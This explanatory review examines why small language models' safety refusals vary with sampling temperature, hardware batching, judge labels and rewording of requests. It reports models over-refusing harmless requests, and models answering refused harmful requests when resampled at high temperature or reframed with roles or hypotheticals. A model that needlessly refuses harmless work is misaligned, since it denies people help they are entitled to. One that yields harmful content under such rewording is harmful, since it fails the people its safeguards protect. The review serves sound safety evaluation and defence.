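# Why safety refusals in small language models are graded rather than absolute

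## What is a refusal, and when is it undecided?

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines a request and gives none of the harmful content requested. Developers train chat models, the language models that answer people in conversation, to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud, malware and the like. Most users see a stock sentence or two in which the model apologizes and says it can't help. The model gives this kind of response with some probability rather than by following a rule. That probability varies from request to request, and for some requests it is far from both 0 and 1.

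"Small model" here means a language model with up to about 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The smallest, with 1 to 4 billion, run on a phone or a laptop. The cut-off is a convention. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) uses "small language models" for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Google's Gemma 3 1B (the number before the "B" is the parameter count in billions). Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, calls models with 7 to 12 billion parameters "small-to-medium scale".

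Many responses fall between refusing and answering. Larsen used a second language model as a judge to label each response as a refusal, a partial response (limited information with caveats or warnings) or compliance (a direct answer to the harmful request). When Larsen compared two judges on the same 35,005 responses, the largest group of disagreements was 1,580 responses that one judge labelled refusals and the other labelled partial. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, splits the middle category into partial refusal, which counts as refusing, and partial compliance, which counts as complying. Some responses that look like refusals have nothing to do with harm. In *Do Stop Me Now*, requests such as "translate the sentence below", with no sentence attached, landed close to the refusals because the model could only explain that it was unable to help.

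### How a chat model produces a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chat software first wraps the user's request in a template that marks where the request ends and the response should begin. The model then computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability of that token is

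$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again for the next one, until it draws a token that ends the response. The draws use pseudo-random numbers, and the random seed is the number that starts their sequence, so a different seed can give a different response to the same prompt.

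Temperature controls how random each draw is. At $T = 1$, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature flattens them, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, and a lower one concentrates them on the most probable tokens. At $T = 0$, the software skips the random draw and always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

The first token of a response is a strong clue to whether the model is refusing. In *SDialog* (2025), Llama-3 8B gave the token "I" (as in "I cannot") an average first-token probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, while the top token on harmless requests, "Here", averaged only 0.26. Refusals start in far fewer ways than answers do. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with potential for misuse. "I" opened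 the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers, which most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%).

Greedy decoding often gives different text on repeated runs, though in principle the text should be the same every time. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts five times each at temperature zero, and all five responses were identical for 73.4% of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% on Qwen 2.5 7B. He tentatively attributes the differences to rounding in the graphics processors' arithmetic. Such rounding matters only where two tokens are almost equally likely, but this can happen at many places in a response of several hundred tokens, and most of them don't affect whether the model refuses.

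### Why training gives a tendency and not a rule

Developers usually begin by training the model on example requests paired with responses. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied the effect of such examples on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their set paired 100 harmful requests with refusals that opened "I can't provide this" and 100 harmless requests with ordinary answers. Training on each pair changes the model's parameters slightly, making that response more probable after that request. Preference training often follows. People or other models compare two responses to the same request, and the training makes the preferred kind of response more probable and the other kind less probable.

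Both stages adjust the same parameters that produce helpful answers, using a finite set of examples, rather than adding a rule such as "if the request is harmful, refuse". How the model treats a request unlike those examples therefore depends on how the training generalises. The aims of safety and helpfulness also conflict. Habibi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small amount of safety data changed refusal behaviour substantially but also led to over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests. Their own 3-billion-parameter model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts in their set. That figure is a share of prompts, so it would be the same if the model always refused 62.7% of them and never refused the rest.

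The arithmetic of softmax points the same way. An exponential is never zero, so however strongly training favours the refusal, the first token of an answer keeps some probability. (Some sampling software discards tokens below a threshold, which can bring that remainder to exactly zero. That is a property of the software, and a change of settings undoes it.)

Training on refusals also changes the start of a response more than the rest. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the fact that once a response has begun as a refusal, the rest is easy to predict from the text so far, so the model learns little from the later tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites measurements that agree with this: the first refusing token typically appears within the first 20 tokens, and safety training alters the early tokens much more than the later ones. A measurement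 taken at the start of a response can therefore roughly substitute for one taken over the whole response.

### The refusal margin

Suppose that only two responses were possible, a refusal with score $z_r$ and an answer with score $z_a$. Call the difference $m = z_r - z_a$ the refusal margin. Putting the two scores into softmax and dividing through gives

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m/T)}.$$

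At $T = 1$, the margin is the log-odds of refusing versus answering. The model is more likely to refuse when the margin is positive, more likely to answer when it is negative, and equally likely to do either when it is zero. The decision boundary is the set of prompts where the margin is zero.

Some invented margins show how the formula behaves:

| Margin $m$ (invented) | Greedy decoding | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
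|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% refusals | 98% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 100% refusals | 55% | 52% |
| −0.2 | 0% refusals | 45% | 48% |

Greedy decoding depends only on the sign of the margin, so it refuses at a margin of 4 and at a margin of 0.2. Sampling at $T = 1$ produces an answer about one time in fifty at the first margin and nearly half the time at the second. When the margin drops from 0.2 to −0.2, greedy decoding goes from always refusing to never refusing, while the sampled refusal rate falls by only ten points. A model that always refuses a request at temperature zero may therefore be almost as likely to answer it as to refuse it at $T = 1$. Prompts with a refusal probability between roughly 40% and 60% form what may be called the coin-flip region. This corresponds to a margin within about 0.4 of zero at $T = 1$, and within about 0.8 at $T = 2$.

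In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) measured a quantity very close to $m$ in real models. For each model family, they listed the one or two tokens that usually open its refusals, added up their probabilities at the first position of the response, and took the log-odds of the sum. This requires only one run of the model and no text generation. When cleaning their data, they dropped harmful requests that scored below zero and harmless requests that scored above it.

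Evidence suggests that greedy decoding hides risk in real models too. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) compares the greedy response to a harmful query with 1,024 sampled ones, and the samples were more toxic on average in all the models tested. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes one prompt for which human labellers marked the greedy response safe and several of the sampled ones harmful.

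In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on seven models, six of them small. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten responses at $T = 2$. On average, 91.9% of the sampled responses were still refusals. But depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts produced at least one coherent response that was not a refusal.

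Those percentages show that a refusal under greedy decoding does not guarantee a refusal under sampling, but they don't measure how many prompts are nearly tied. Ten draws can reveal a non-refusal even when refusal is very likely. A prompt with a refusal probability of 97% at $T = 2$ has about a 26% chance of producing at least one non-refusal in ten draws, yet by the formula above the model would refuse the same prompt 99.9% of the time at $T = 1$. Some of the prompts were also harmless requests that the model had refused needlessly, so answering them does no damage.

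### What the formula leaves out

Real responses are many tokens long, and a refusal can be worded in many ways. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines refusal probability more fully. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the refusal probability is the sum of these products over a list of refusing phrases. The result depends on how complete the list is. Habibi and colleagues used a single phrase, "I can't", and found that its log-probability was very low even for prompts the model refused; the best cut-off on their fitted score was near −28. At best, the probability of one phrase may help rank prompts, but it does not measure the overall probability of refusal.

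*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines a margin as the log-probability of a specific refusal minus that of a specific helpful answer. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so a long answer tends to score lower than a short refusal even when the model would nearly always answer in some form. The margin is therefore useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same pairs of texts, but it is a poor guide to which prompts leave a model evenly balanced between refusing and answering.

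Temperature also acts at every token rather than once on the whole response. Howard and colleagues found that 43% of Qwen2.5-7B samples at $T = 2$ departed from the wording of the greedy refusal within four tokens. About half of those switched to a different refusal phrase, and the rest no longer matched any known refusal opening. Yet on the prompts from the same benchmark that the model refused under greedy decoding, about 93% of sampled responses were still refusals, so many of the responses without a known refusal opening must have ended up refusing.

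A response can also switch from complying to refusing midway. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tracked the balance between complying and refusing words at each step as four open models responded to jailbreak attempts. The balance started on the complying side and then moved to refusal in 40.0% of failed attempts and 7.7% of successful ones. Ordinary requests probably produce fewer such switches. Among the greedy refusals that Howard and colleagues' opening-phrase detector missed, only 4.3% began as if complying and declined later.

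In reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they respond, the uncertainty comes earlier. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) identifies prompts for which different chains of thought lead to different outcomes, but the outcome hardly varies once the chain is complete. For these prompts, whether the model will refuse is largely settled before the first token of the final response.

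Lastly, the formula has no category for partial responses, so anyone who uses it has to count them as either refusals or compliance. That choice can change the results a lot. When Gondil stopped counting partial refusals as refusals, the measured accuracy of Claude and GPT models at predicting their own refusals changed by 15 to 32 percentage points.

### Three meanings of "near the boundary"

Researchers call a request borderline on three different grounds, and a request can be borderline on one of them and clear-cut on another.

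A refusal is undecided in one sense when the same prompt gets different answers. The prompt's refusal probability is the share of refusals when it is sent many times under fixed settings. (Larsen found that 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, drew more than one label in 20 runs at mixed temperatures.) An absolute refusal in this sense has a probability of exactly 1. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) states this condition formally and meets it with constrained decoding. If a separate classifier, called a guard model, labels the prompt harmful, the software permits only the tokens of a set refusal. Without that constraint, any finite margin in favour of refusal would leave the probability below 1. The certainty comes from the software around the model and covers only the prompts that the guard model labels correctly.

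A refusal can also be undecided in the sense that close variants of a prompt get different answers. Gondil sent each of 300 requests to four large models in an original wording and two paraphrases, sorted the requests by the share of refusals, and reported that almost none fell between 40% and 60%. He concludes that true ambiguity is rare. But three responses can only give a share of 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so that range would stay nearly empty whatever the models did. The design also can't distinguish a model that wavers on every wording from one that always refuses two wordings and always answers the third. A refusal is absolute in this sense only if the model refuses every wording of the request. Tests can disprove this but not prove it, because nobody can list all the wordings.

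Finally, a request may be borderline because its margin, measured inside the model, is small. Arditi and colleagues' log-odds are one such measure. Others use the model's internal activations, measured along the refusal direction, which affects whether the model refuses. A small margin at $T = 1$ implies mixed answers to the same prompt, so far as the two-outcome formula holds. We can infer less from it about reworded versions of the prompt. With invented numbers again, the model refuses a prompt at $m = 3$ 95% of the time, but if a slight rewording lowers the margin by 4, it refuses the new prompt only 27% of the time.

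Under greedy decoding, any margin above zero would be enough for a refusal to repeat every time, rounding aside. Under sampling, only an infinite margin would make refusal certain, so in practice the margin must be large. By the formula, limiting answers to one in a million requires a margin of about 13.8 at $T = 1$ and 27.6 at $T = 2$, and the refusal would have to stay that far ahead at each later point where the response could still turn into an answer. *SDialog* reports an average probability of 0.95 for "I" on harmful requests, which corresponds to log-odds of about 2.9.

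## How often does the same request get both a refusal and an answer?

A small model rarely gives both an outright refusal and a full answer to the same harmful request. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models, 20 times each. On average, about a quarter of the prompts got responses with more than one label, but most of these changes were between a partial response and another label. About 4% of the prompts got both a refusal and full compliance.

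### Twenty runs of every prompt

Larsen tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five random seeds at each. Each model produced 20 responses to every prompt, and the four models produced 70,080 in all. The December 2025 version of the paper gives the source of the prompts as BeaverTails, a dataset built for safety training, but the October 2026 revision describes direct requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. The source matters because the results depend heavily on the mix of prompts.

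To measure consistency, Larsen defined a Safety Stability Index. If $n_c$ of a prompt's $N$ responses carry the label $c$, then

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}.$$

The index is the share of runs that received the most common label. A prompt with 17 refusals, 2 partial responses and 1 compliant response scores 0.85. Twenty identical labels give 1, and an even three-way split would give a third. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8, so no label reached 16 of the 20 runs. The flip rate is a looser measure because it includes any prompt with even one response out of 20 labeled differently from the rest.

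| Model | Flip rate | Unstable prompts | Refusals, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.3% | 6.7% | 78.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.8% | 11.8% | 92.5% |

Qwen 3 8B had both the highest refusal rate and the highest flip rate, so a high refusal rate does not guarantee consistency. However, on average, it still refused the prompts that flipped in most runs. Only 7.5% of its responses were not refusals, and even if all of those came from prompts that flipped, those prompts would still have been refused in about 73% of runs on average.

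### The effect of temperature

Larsen also calculated flip rates at each temperature separately.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

These rates are lower than the 20-run rates partly because each prompt was run only five times and had fewer chances to flip. The average rate more than doubles between $T = 0$ and $T = 1.0$, with about half of the rise occurring between 0 and 0.3. The average index falls only from 0.977 to 0.942 over the same range. Most prompts are far enough from the decision boundary that ordinary temperatures don't affect them.

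A higher temperature doesn't necessarily make a model more compliant overall. On Llama 3.1 8B, full compliance was rarest at $T = 1.0$, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suspects that the text was less coherent at that temperature and engaged less with the request. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeated 90 prompts on four models, including Gemma 3N E4B, which has an effective size of about 4 billion parameters. Between $T = 0$ and $T = 0.8$, the failure rate stayed roughly level for Gemma, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o, and fell from about 8% to about 3% for GPT-OSS-20B.

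An increase in flips between refusal and answer, with a steady average refusal rate, is consistent with the temperature formula, because a higher temperature moves prompts on both sides of the boundary towards an even split.

### How many runs are enough?

Most safety benchmarks run each prompt once. To test how reliable this is, Larsen treated the majority label over all 20 runs of Llama 3.1 8B as correct and drew smaller samples from those runs. A single run matched the majority label for 92.5% of prompts, three runs for 95.1%, five for 96.3% and ten for 97.8%.

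At a fixed temperature, a single run matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at $T = 1.0$. Using three runs at $T = 1.0$ raised agreement to 94.8%. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, and more where the stakes are high.

These figures slightly overstate the reliability of small samples, because the runs being tested also helped decide the majority. The single-run figure is the average index, since a run picked at random has the most common label with probability equal to the prompt's index.

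The majority label doesn't show how often a model refuses a prompt. A prompt that the model refuses in 11 of 20 runs gets the same label as one it refuses in all 20. Estimating the refusal probability takes many more runs than finding the majority label. If a model refuses in half of 20 runs, the 95% margin of error is still about 22 percentage points either way.

Broadwater ran each prompt 100 times at temperature zero and argues that this repetition exposes failures that a few runs miss. Safe and coherent responses scored 1, evasive ones that never clearly refused scored 0.5, and harmful or garbled ones scored 0. Gemma 3N E4B averaged 0.978 over three runs per prompt. Over 100 runs per prompt, 80.5% of its responses were safe, 14.1% were evasive and 5.4% were harmful, which gives an average of 0.876.

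The number of runs can't explain that gap, because extra runs make an average more precise but don't systematically lower it. A difference of 0.1 is also too large to be chance with 270 responses, so something else probably differed between the two measurements. But extra runs do reliably reduce the number of prompts that never fail, and this number fell for all four models. The average failure rate also doesn't measure how often a model switches between refusing and answering the same prompt, because Gemma's 19.5% could come from about a fifth of the prompts failing every time.

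### Flips that depend on the label

A label can change because of the judge as well as the model. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same responses from two of the models, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. Because most responses were plain refusals, judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 71%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

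The two judges agreed much more often on refusals than on other labels. When at least one judge labelled a response a refusal, both did in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for partial responses and 41% for compliance. In 940 cases the Llama judge labelled a response a refusal and the Claude judge labelled it full compliance, while the reverse happened only six times. Because the judges often disagreed about partial responses, a change between that label and a neighbouring one is weak evidence that the model's behaviour changed.

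When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He points out that the difference isn't a clean measure of judge error, because excluding disputed responses may also exclude truly borderline ones. Excluding them also leaves some prompts with fewer than 20 runs, and so fewer chances to flip.

Larsen then removed the partial category in two ways. Counting partial responses as compliance lowered the four models' average flip rate from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%.

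Larsen doesn't give the share of prompts that drew both a refusal and full compliance, but it can be calculated from those three rates. A prompt flips under the stricter scoring if it drew a refusal and any other kind of response, and under the lenient scoring if it drew full compliance and any other kind. Every prompt in the 24.9% flips under at least one scoring, and the prompts that flip under both are exactly those that drew both a refusal and full compliance. Their share is 17.8 + 11.4 − 24.9 = 4.3%.

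| Labels drawn in 20 runs | Share of prompts, average of four models |
|---|---|
| One label throughout | 75.1% |
| Refusal and partial response only | 13.5% |
| Partial response and compliance only | 7.1% |
| Refusal and compliance, with or without partial responses | 4.3% |

About one harmful prompt in 23 got both a refusal and an answer. The true share could be lower, because one mislabelled response out of 20 is enough to put a prompt in this group. It could also be higher, because more runs would turn up rarer responses.

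The three labels also make it easy to misread an index near 0.5 as an even chance of refusal. Larsen classes the 7.9% of prompts that score from 0.4 to 0.6 as highly unstable. One of his examples, at 0.55, drew 2 refusals, 11 partial responses and 7 compliant ones, so the model refused that request a tenth of the time. Another, at 0.45, drew 3 refusals, 9 partial responses and 8 compliant ones. A third, at 0.50, did draw 10 refusals in 20 runs, but only 3 of its other responses were fully compliant.

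### Copyright and self-harm

The least stable prompts are mostly requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and reported these results.

| Category | Prompts | Average index | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

On copyright requests, 45.9% of responses were fully compliant. Larsen suggests that training leaves it unclear whether reproducing such text is harmful, while the guidance on self-harm is clear. That seems plausible, but 15 prompts is a very small sample. Although none were unstable, that result is compatible with a true rate of instability of up to about 18%.

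The category figures are inconsistent with the overall ones. They imply about 100 unstable copyright prompts, 26 about hacking and 6 about misinformation, which makes 132, but Larsen's overall figure for Llama 3.1 8B is 14.3% of 876 prompts, or 125. The index has the same problem, because an average of 0.925 over 876 prompts implies a total shortfall from perfect stability of about 66, but the shortfalls in those three categories alone add up to about 70.

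Larsen doesn't explain the mismatch. He may have counted some prompts twice, since keyword categories can overlap. A handful of double counts wouldn't be enough, though, because almost none of the remaining 600 or so prompts would then be unstable. The overlap would have to be larger, or the category figures may rest on different labels. The exact share of unstable prompts that concern copyright is therefore uncertain, but the gap between copyright and the other categories is too wide for the mismatch to reverse it. If the count of 100 is right, only about 25 of the other 764 prompts (3.3%) were unstable.

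The headline rate of unstable prompts would probably have been much lower for the same models if the test set had contained fewer copyright requests. A model that sometimes recites a protected text and sometimes declines is inconsistent, but few people would call it dangerous.

Other features of the prompts predict instability only weakly. Prompts with openly alarming words were slightly more stable (a correlation of 0.18 with the index), and prompts of several sentences were slightly less stable (−0.21). Given a random pair of one stable and one unstable prompt, a statistical model using eight such surface features picked out the unstable one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larsen presents these results as exploratory.

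### Flips at temperature zero

Even under greedy decoding, 5% to 12% of Larsen's prompts flipped between refusal and answer. He could separate the two likely causes, the judge and the hardware, by looking at prompts whose five greedy responses were identical, because any difference between their labels must come from the judge.

The Claude judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Larsen left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, so its labels also involved some randomness.

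At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 greedy flips are judge errors, and the real number is probably higher because the check covers only prompts with identical responses. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, its errors alone would produce about 51 flips. On Llama, the same calculation gives one or two flips out of about 45, so most of Llama's greedy flips seem to come from real changes in the text. Larsen couldn't run the check on the other two models.

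Those changes in the text probably come from batching. Serving software usually processes several requests together, and the batch size can alter the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers. A different order changes the rounding, which can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B at temperature zero. Changing the batch size altered 0.51% of labels on safety prompts and 0.14% on ordinary test questions. Kadadekar then reran 55 cases where a label had changed, in two ways. With the standard version of vLLM, the serving program Larsen also used, 22 labels flipped. No labels or responses changed with routines that keep the arithmetic the same at any batch size.

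Real flips between refusal and answer are rare. A reviewer read 63 apparent flips and judged only 17 genuine. The rest were scoring errors, such as when the automatic scorer misread a reworded refusal. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%, but this is a rough estimate because only one reviewer checked the flips. Across 15 models, mostly in the same size range, the uncorrected rate for safety prompts ranged from zero to 2.39%. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81, so batching didn't generally make these models less safe.

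Kadadekar's rate is far below Larsen's 5% to 12%, but the two aren't directly comparable because Kadadekar compared the same prompt under different batch conditions, whereas Larsen ran every prompt five times and allowed a partial label. A large share of the flips Kadadekar checked by hand were false, which suggests that Larsen's greedy flip rates would shrink if someone read the responses.

### Refusals at high temperature

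Howard and colleagues resampled greedy refusals at temperatures up to $T = 2.0$, well above Larsen's range. A model should answer about half of their 2,650 prompts, so some of the greedy refusals were needless. Three judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal.

At $T = 2.0$, an average of 91.9% of sampled responses remained refusals. Results ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, the only large model in the test, on one benchmark to 97.9% for Gemma 4 12B on another. Among the models small enough for a phone or laptop, Gemma 4 E2B kept 93% to 96% of its refusals and Gemma 4 E4B kept 86% to 90%. Incoherent text counted as a lost refusal, so some of the losses were gibberish rather than answers.

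A minority of prompts seems to account for most of the lost refusals. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal in each sample, about 57% of prompts would lose it at least once in ten samples. Even the worst model gave a coherent non-refusal for only 38.2% of prompts. Gibberish explains part of the gap, because it counts as a lost refusal but not as a coherent non-refusal. The gap is still wide enough that most refusals under greedy decoding must be lost less than 8.1% of the time when sampling.

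The losses are much smaller at ordinary temperatures. Llama 3.1 8B kept 98.5% to 99.7% of its greedy refusals at $T = 1.0$, depending on the benchmark, and about 92% at $T = 2.0$. The higher setting is somewhat artificial, because 99.97% of the model's completions at $T = 2.0$ were degenerate text under its default settings, so Howard and colleagues switched to a sampling method that discards more of the improbable tokens.

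Their remedy, refusal-gated decoding, uses the greedy response to decide whether to sample at all:

1. The software starts a greedy response and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings.
2. If the text stops matching the list, the software throws it away and samples a fresh response to the original prompt at the high temperature.
3. If the text continues to match, the software finishes the greedy refusal and returns it.

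The list combines common refusal openings with 2 to 20 that the researchers found for each model. The check takes little time because most non-refusals differ from every opening on the list within a token or two, and the software can reuse its processing of the prompt. It added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for requests that the model didn't refuse.

With the gate, the average share of refusals that survived $T = 2.0$ rose from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell from between 14.5% and 38.2%, depending on the model, to between 1.5% and 11.9%. Most of the remaining losses occur when a greedy refusal opens with words that aren't on the list. The gate missed 20.3% of Qwen 2.5 7B's greedy refusals this way, but only 2.5% of Llama's. Depending on the model, between 21% and 40% of the responses sampled after such a miss were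 no longer refusals. This is well above the 8.1% average for direct sampling, so refusals with unusual openings may be weaker to begin with.

The gate restores only what the model would have done under greedy decoding. It makes the model refuse nearly every time when a request is barely on the refusing side of the boundary, but offers no protection against requests barely on the other side. It also makes needless refusals of harmless requests more consistent.

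### How large is the coin-flip region?

None of these researchers counted the prompts with a refusal probability between 40% and 60%, but their results set rough limits on the number. When Larsen counted partial responses as compliance, 5.3% of prompts were unstable, meaning they drew between 5 and 15 refusals in 20 runs. A prompt with a true refusal probability of 50% would land in that band about 99% of the time, so few prompts near 50% should fall outside it. The band is also much wider than the 40% to 60% range. If the prompts in it were spread evenly, about 2.4% of all prompts would have drawn between 8 and 12 refusals.

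Larsen's figure pools four temperatures, which could hide some prompts that are refused about half the time at $T = 1.0$. The two-outcome formula gives a prompt with a margin of 0.4 a refusal probability of 60% at $T = 1.0$, but an average of about 76% across the four temperatures. The near-even region at $T = 1.0$ may therefore be somewhat larger than the pooled results suggest.

Separately, the results from Howard and colleagues imply that at most about 4% of the prompts Llama 3.1 8B refused under greedy decoding had a refusal probability of 60% or less at $T = 1.0$. On the benchmark where the model lost the most refusals, 1.5% of the sampled responses to these prompts were no longer refusals, whereas a prompt with a refusal probability of 60% or less would lose at least 40% of its refusals. This limit doesn't cover prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding but might refuse almost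 half the time at $T = 1.0$. At $T = 2.0$, the same reasoning gives a much looser limit of about 20%, averaged over the seven models.

There is less evidence for models under 4 billion parameters. Kadadekar used only greedy decoding, which can't show how evenly a prompt's responses split between refusals and answers. For Gemma 4 E2B at $T = 2.0$, at most about 17% of greedily refused prompts get both, and the true share could be far smaller.

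For models of 7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures up to 1.0, an estimated 2% to 5% of direct harmful requests are about as likely to be refused as answered. Requests for copyrighted text probably make up most of them.

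## How far does a change of wording or framing move the answer?

Paraphrasing a set of harmful requests barely changes how often a model refuses them on average, but it turns some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals. Other changes can shift the average much more. Adding one alarming word can raise the refusal rate in small models by up to 49 percentage points, and changing the stated purpose of a request moved the rate in two large models by 85 to 100 points.

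### Probing the boundary from outside

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can probe its decision boundary without seeing its internals. The tester takes a prompt that the model refuses, writes a set of variants, sends each one, and counts the refusals, partial responses and compliant responses. Entropy condenses that mix into one number. If $p_k$ is the share of responses with label $k$, the entropy in bits is

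$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

If the model refuses all 25 variants of a prompt, the entropy of the labels is zero. If one variant gets a different label, the shares are 0.96 and 0.04, and $H = 0.96 \times 0.059 + 0.04 \times 4.644 \approx 0.24$.

| Non-refusals among 25 variants (all with one label) | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 1.00 |

With three labels, the maximum entropy is about 1.58 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on which label is most common, so 24 refusals and one compliant response give the same value as 24 compliant responses and one refusal. It is therefore only meaningful alongside the refusal rate.

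In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) calls this measure refusal boundary entropy and applies it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, neither of which is a small model. He started with 66 prompts that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused, all asking for malicious software or related text. Each prompt had 25 variants, which gave the model a role, changed the amount of detail requested, added a safety restriction, made the request hypothetical, or made it more abstract. He labelled the 3,274 responses by hand.

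| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Variants refused | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Partial responses | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Full compliance | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Base prompts with at least one non-refusal | 31.8% | 27.7% |
| Entropy of all responses pooled | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The non-refusals were concentrated in a minority of prompts. If GPT-4o had the same 4.4% chance of not refusing each variant, about two thirds of the base prompts would have produced at least one non-refusal in 25 attempts. Only 18 of the 65 did, with about four non-refusals each, so GPT-4o still refused most variants of those 18 prompts. The median base prompt had an entropy of zero on both models.

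The content of the request mattered far more than its phrasing. GPT-4.1 did not refuse 24.0% of the variants of requests for ransomware text, such as ransom notes, and GPT-4o did not refuse 16.0%. Both models refused every variant of the requests for malware code. The link between the kind of variant and the outcome was weak (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was below 0.09 for both models). The ransomware figures may rest on very few base prompts, since six and four non-refusals among the 25 variants of a single prompt would give exactly those percentages.

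Some of the non-refusals may also have been correct. Two of the five kinds of variant ask for something milder than the original, such as a non-operational description or a general concept, and a model that refuses to write a harmful program may be right to describe one in general terms. Most non-refusals (59 of 87 on GPT-4.1 and 55 of 71 on GPT-4o) were full compliance, which Heverin reserved for responses that supplied the requested item or enough detail to create it. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model that supplied a milder item on request could get the same label. Each variant also got only one response, so some of the changes might have appeared if Heverin had rerun the original wording.

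### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, controlled for both problems. They tested 370 harmful requests, each in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. A judge model checked whether each version kept the original intent. Five large or proprietary models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, then responded to every version at temperature zero.

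The average refusal rate stayed between 75% and 82% whichever form they used, and no form was the most dangerous for every model. Yet 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe response in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Chance didn't produce these changes. When the researchers sent the original wording five times to two of the models, not one of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in wording. (The same check would probably find more noise in small models, since Larsen saw labels change at temperature zero.)

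When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, between 6% and 18% also went from an answer in the original form to a refusal in another. The two sets of prompts don't match item by item, so their rates aren't strictly comparable, but both results fit the idea of a refusal margin. If rewording raises the margin of some prompts and lowers that of others by similar amounts, the average hardly changes. Under greedy decoding, only prompts whose margin is smaller than the shift switch between answer and refusal.

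The same requests tended to fail in several forms. If failures in the five forms had been independent, 26% to 58% of requests would have received at least one unsafe answer, but the actual shares were 12% to 28%. Some of this overlap may exist because the same Chinese machine-translation software produced three of the four rewordings. Even so, testing a single form would have found only about 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five, and testing three forms would have found about 85%.

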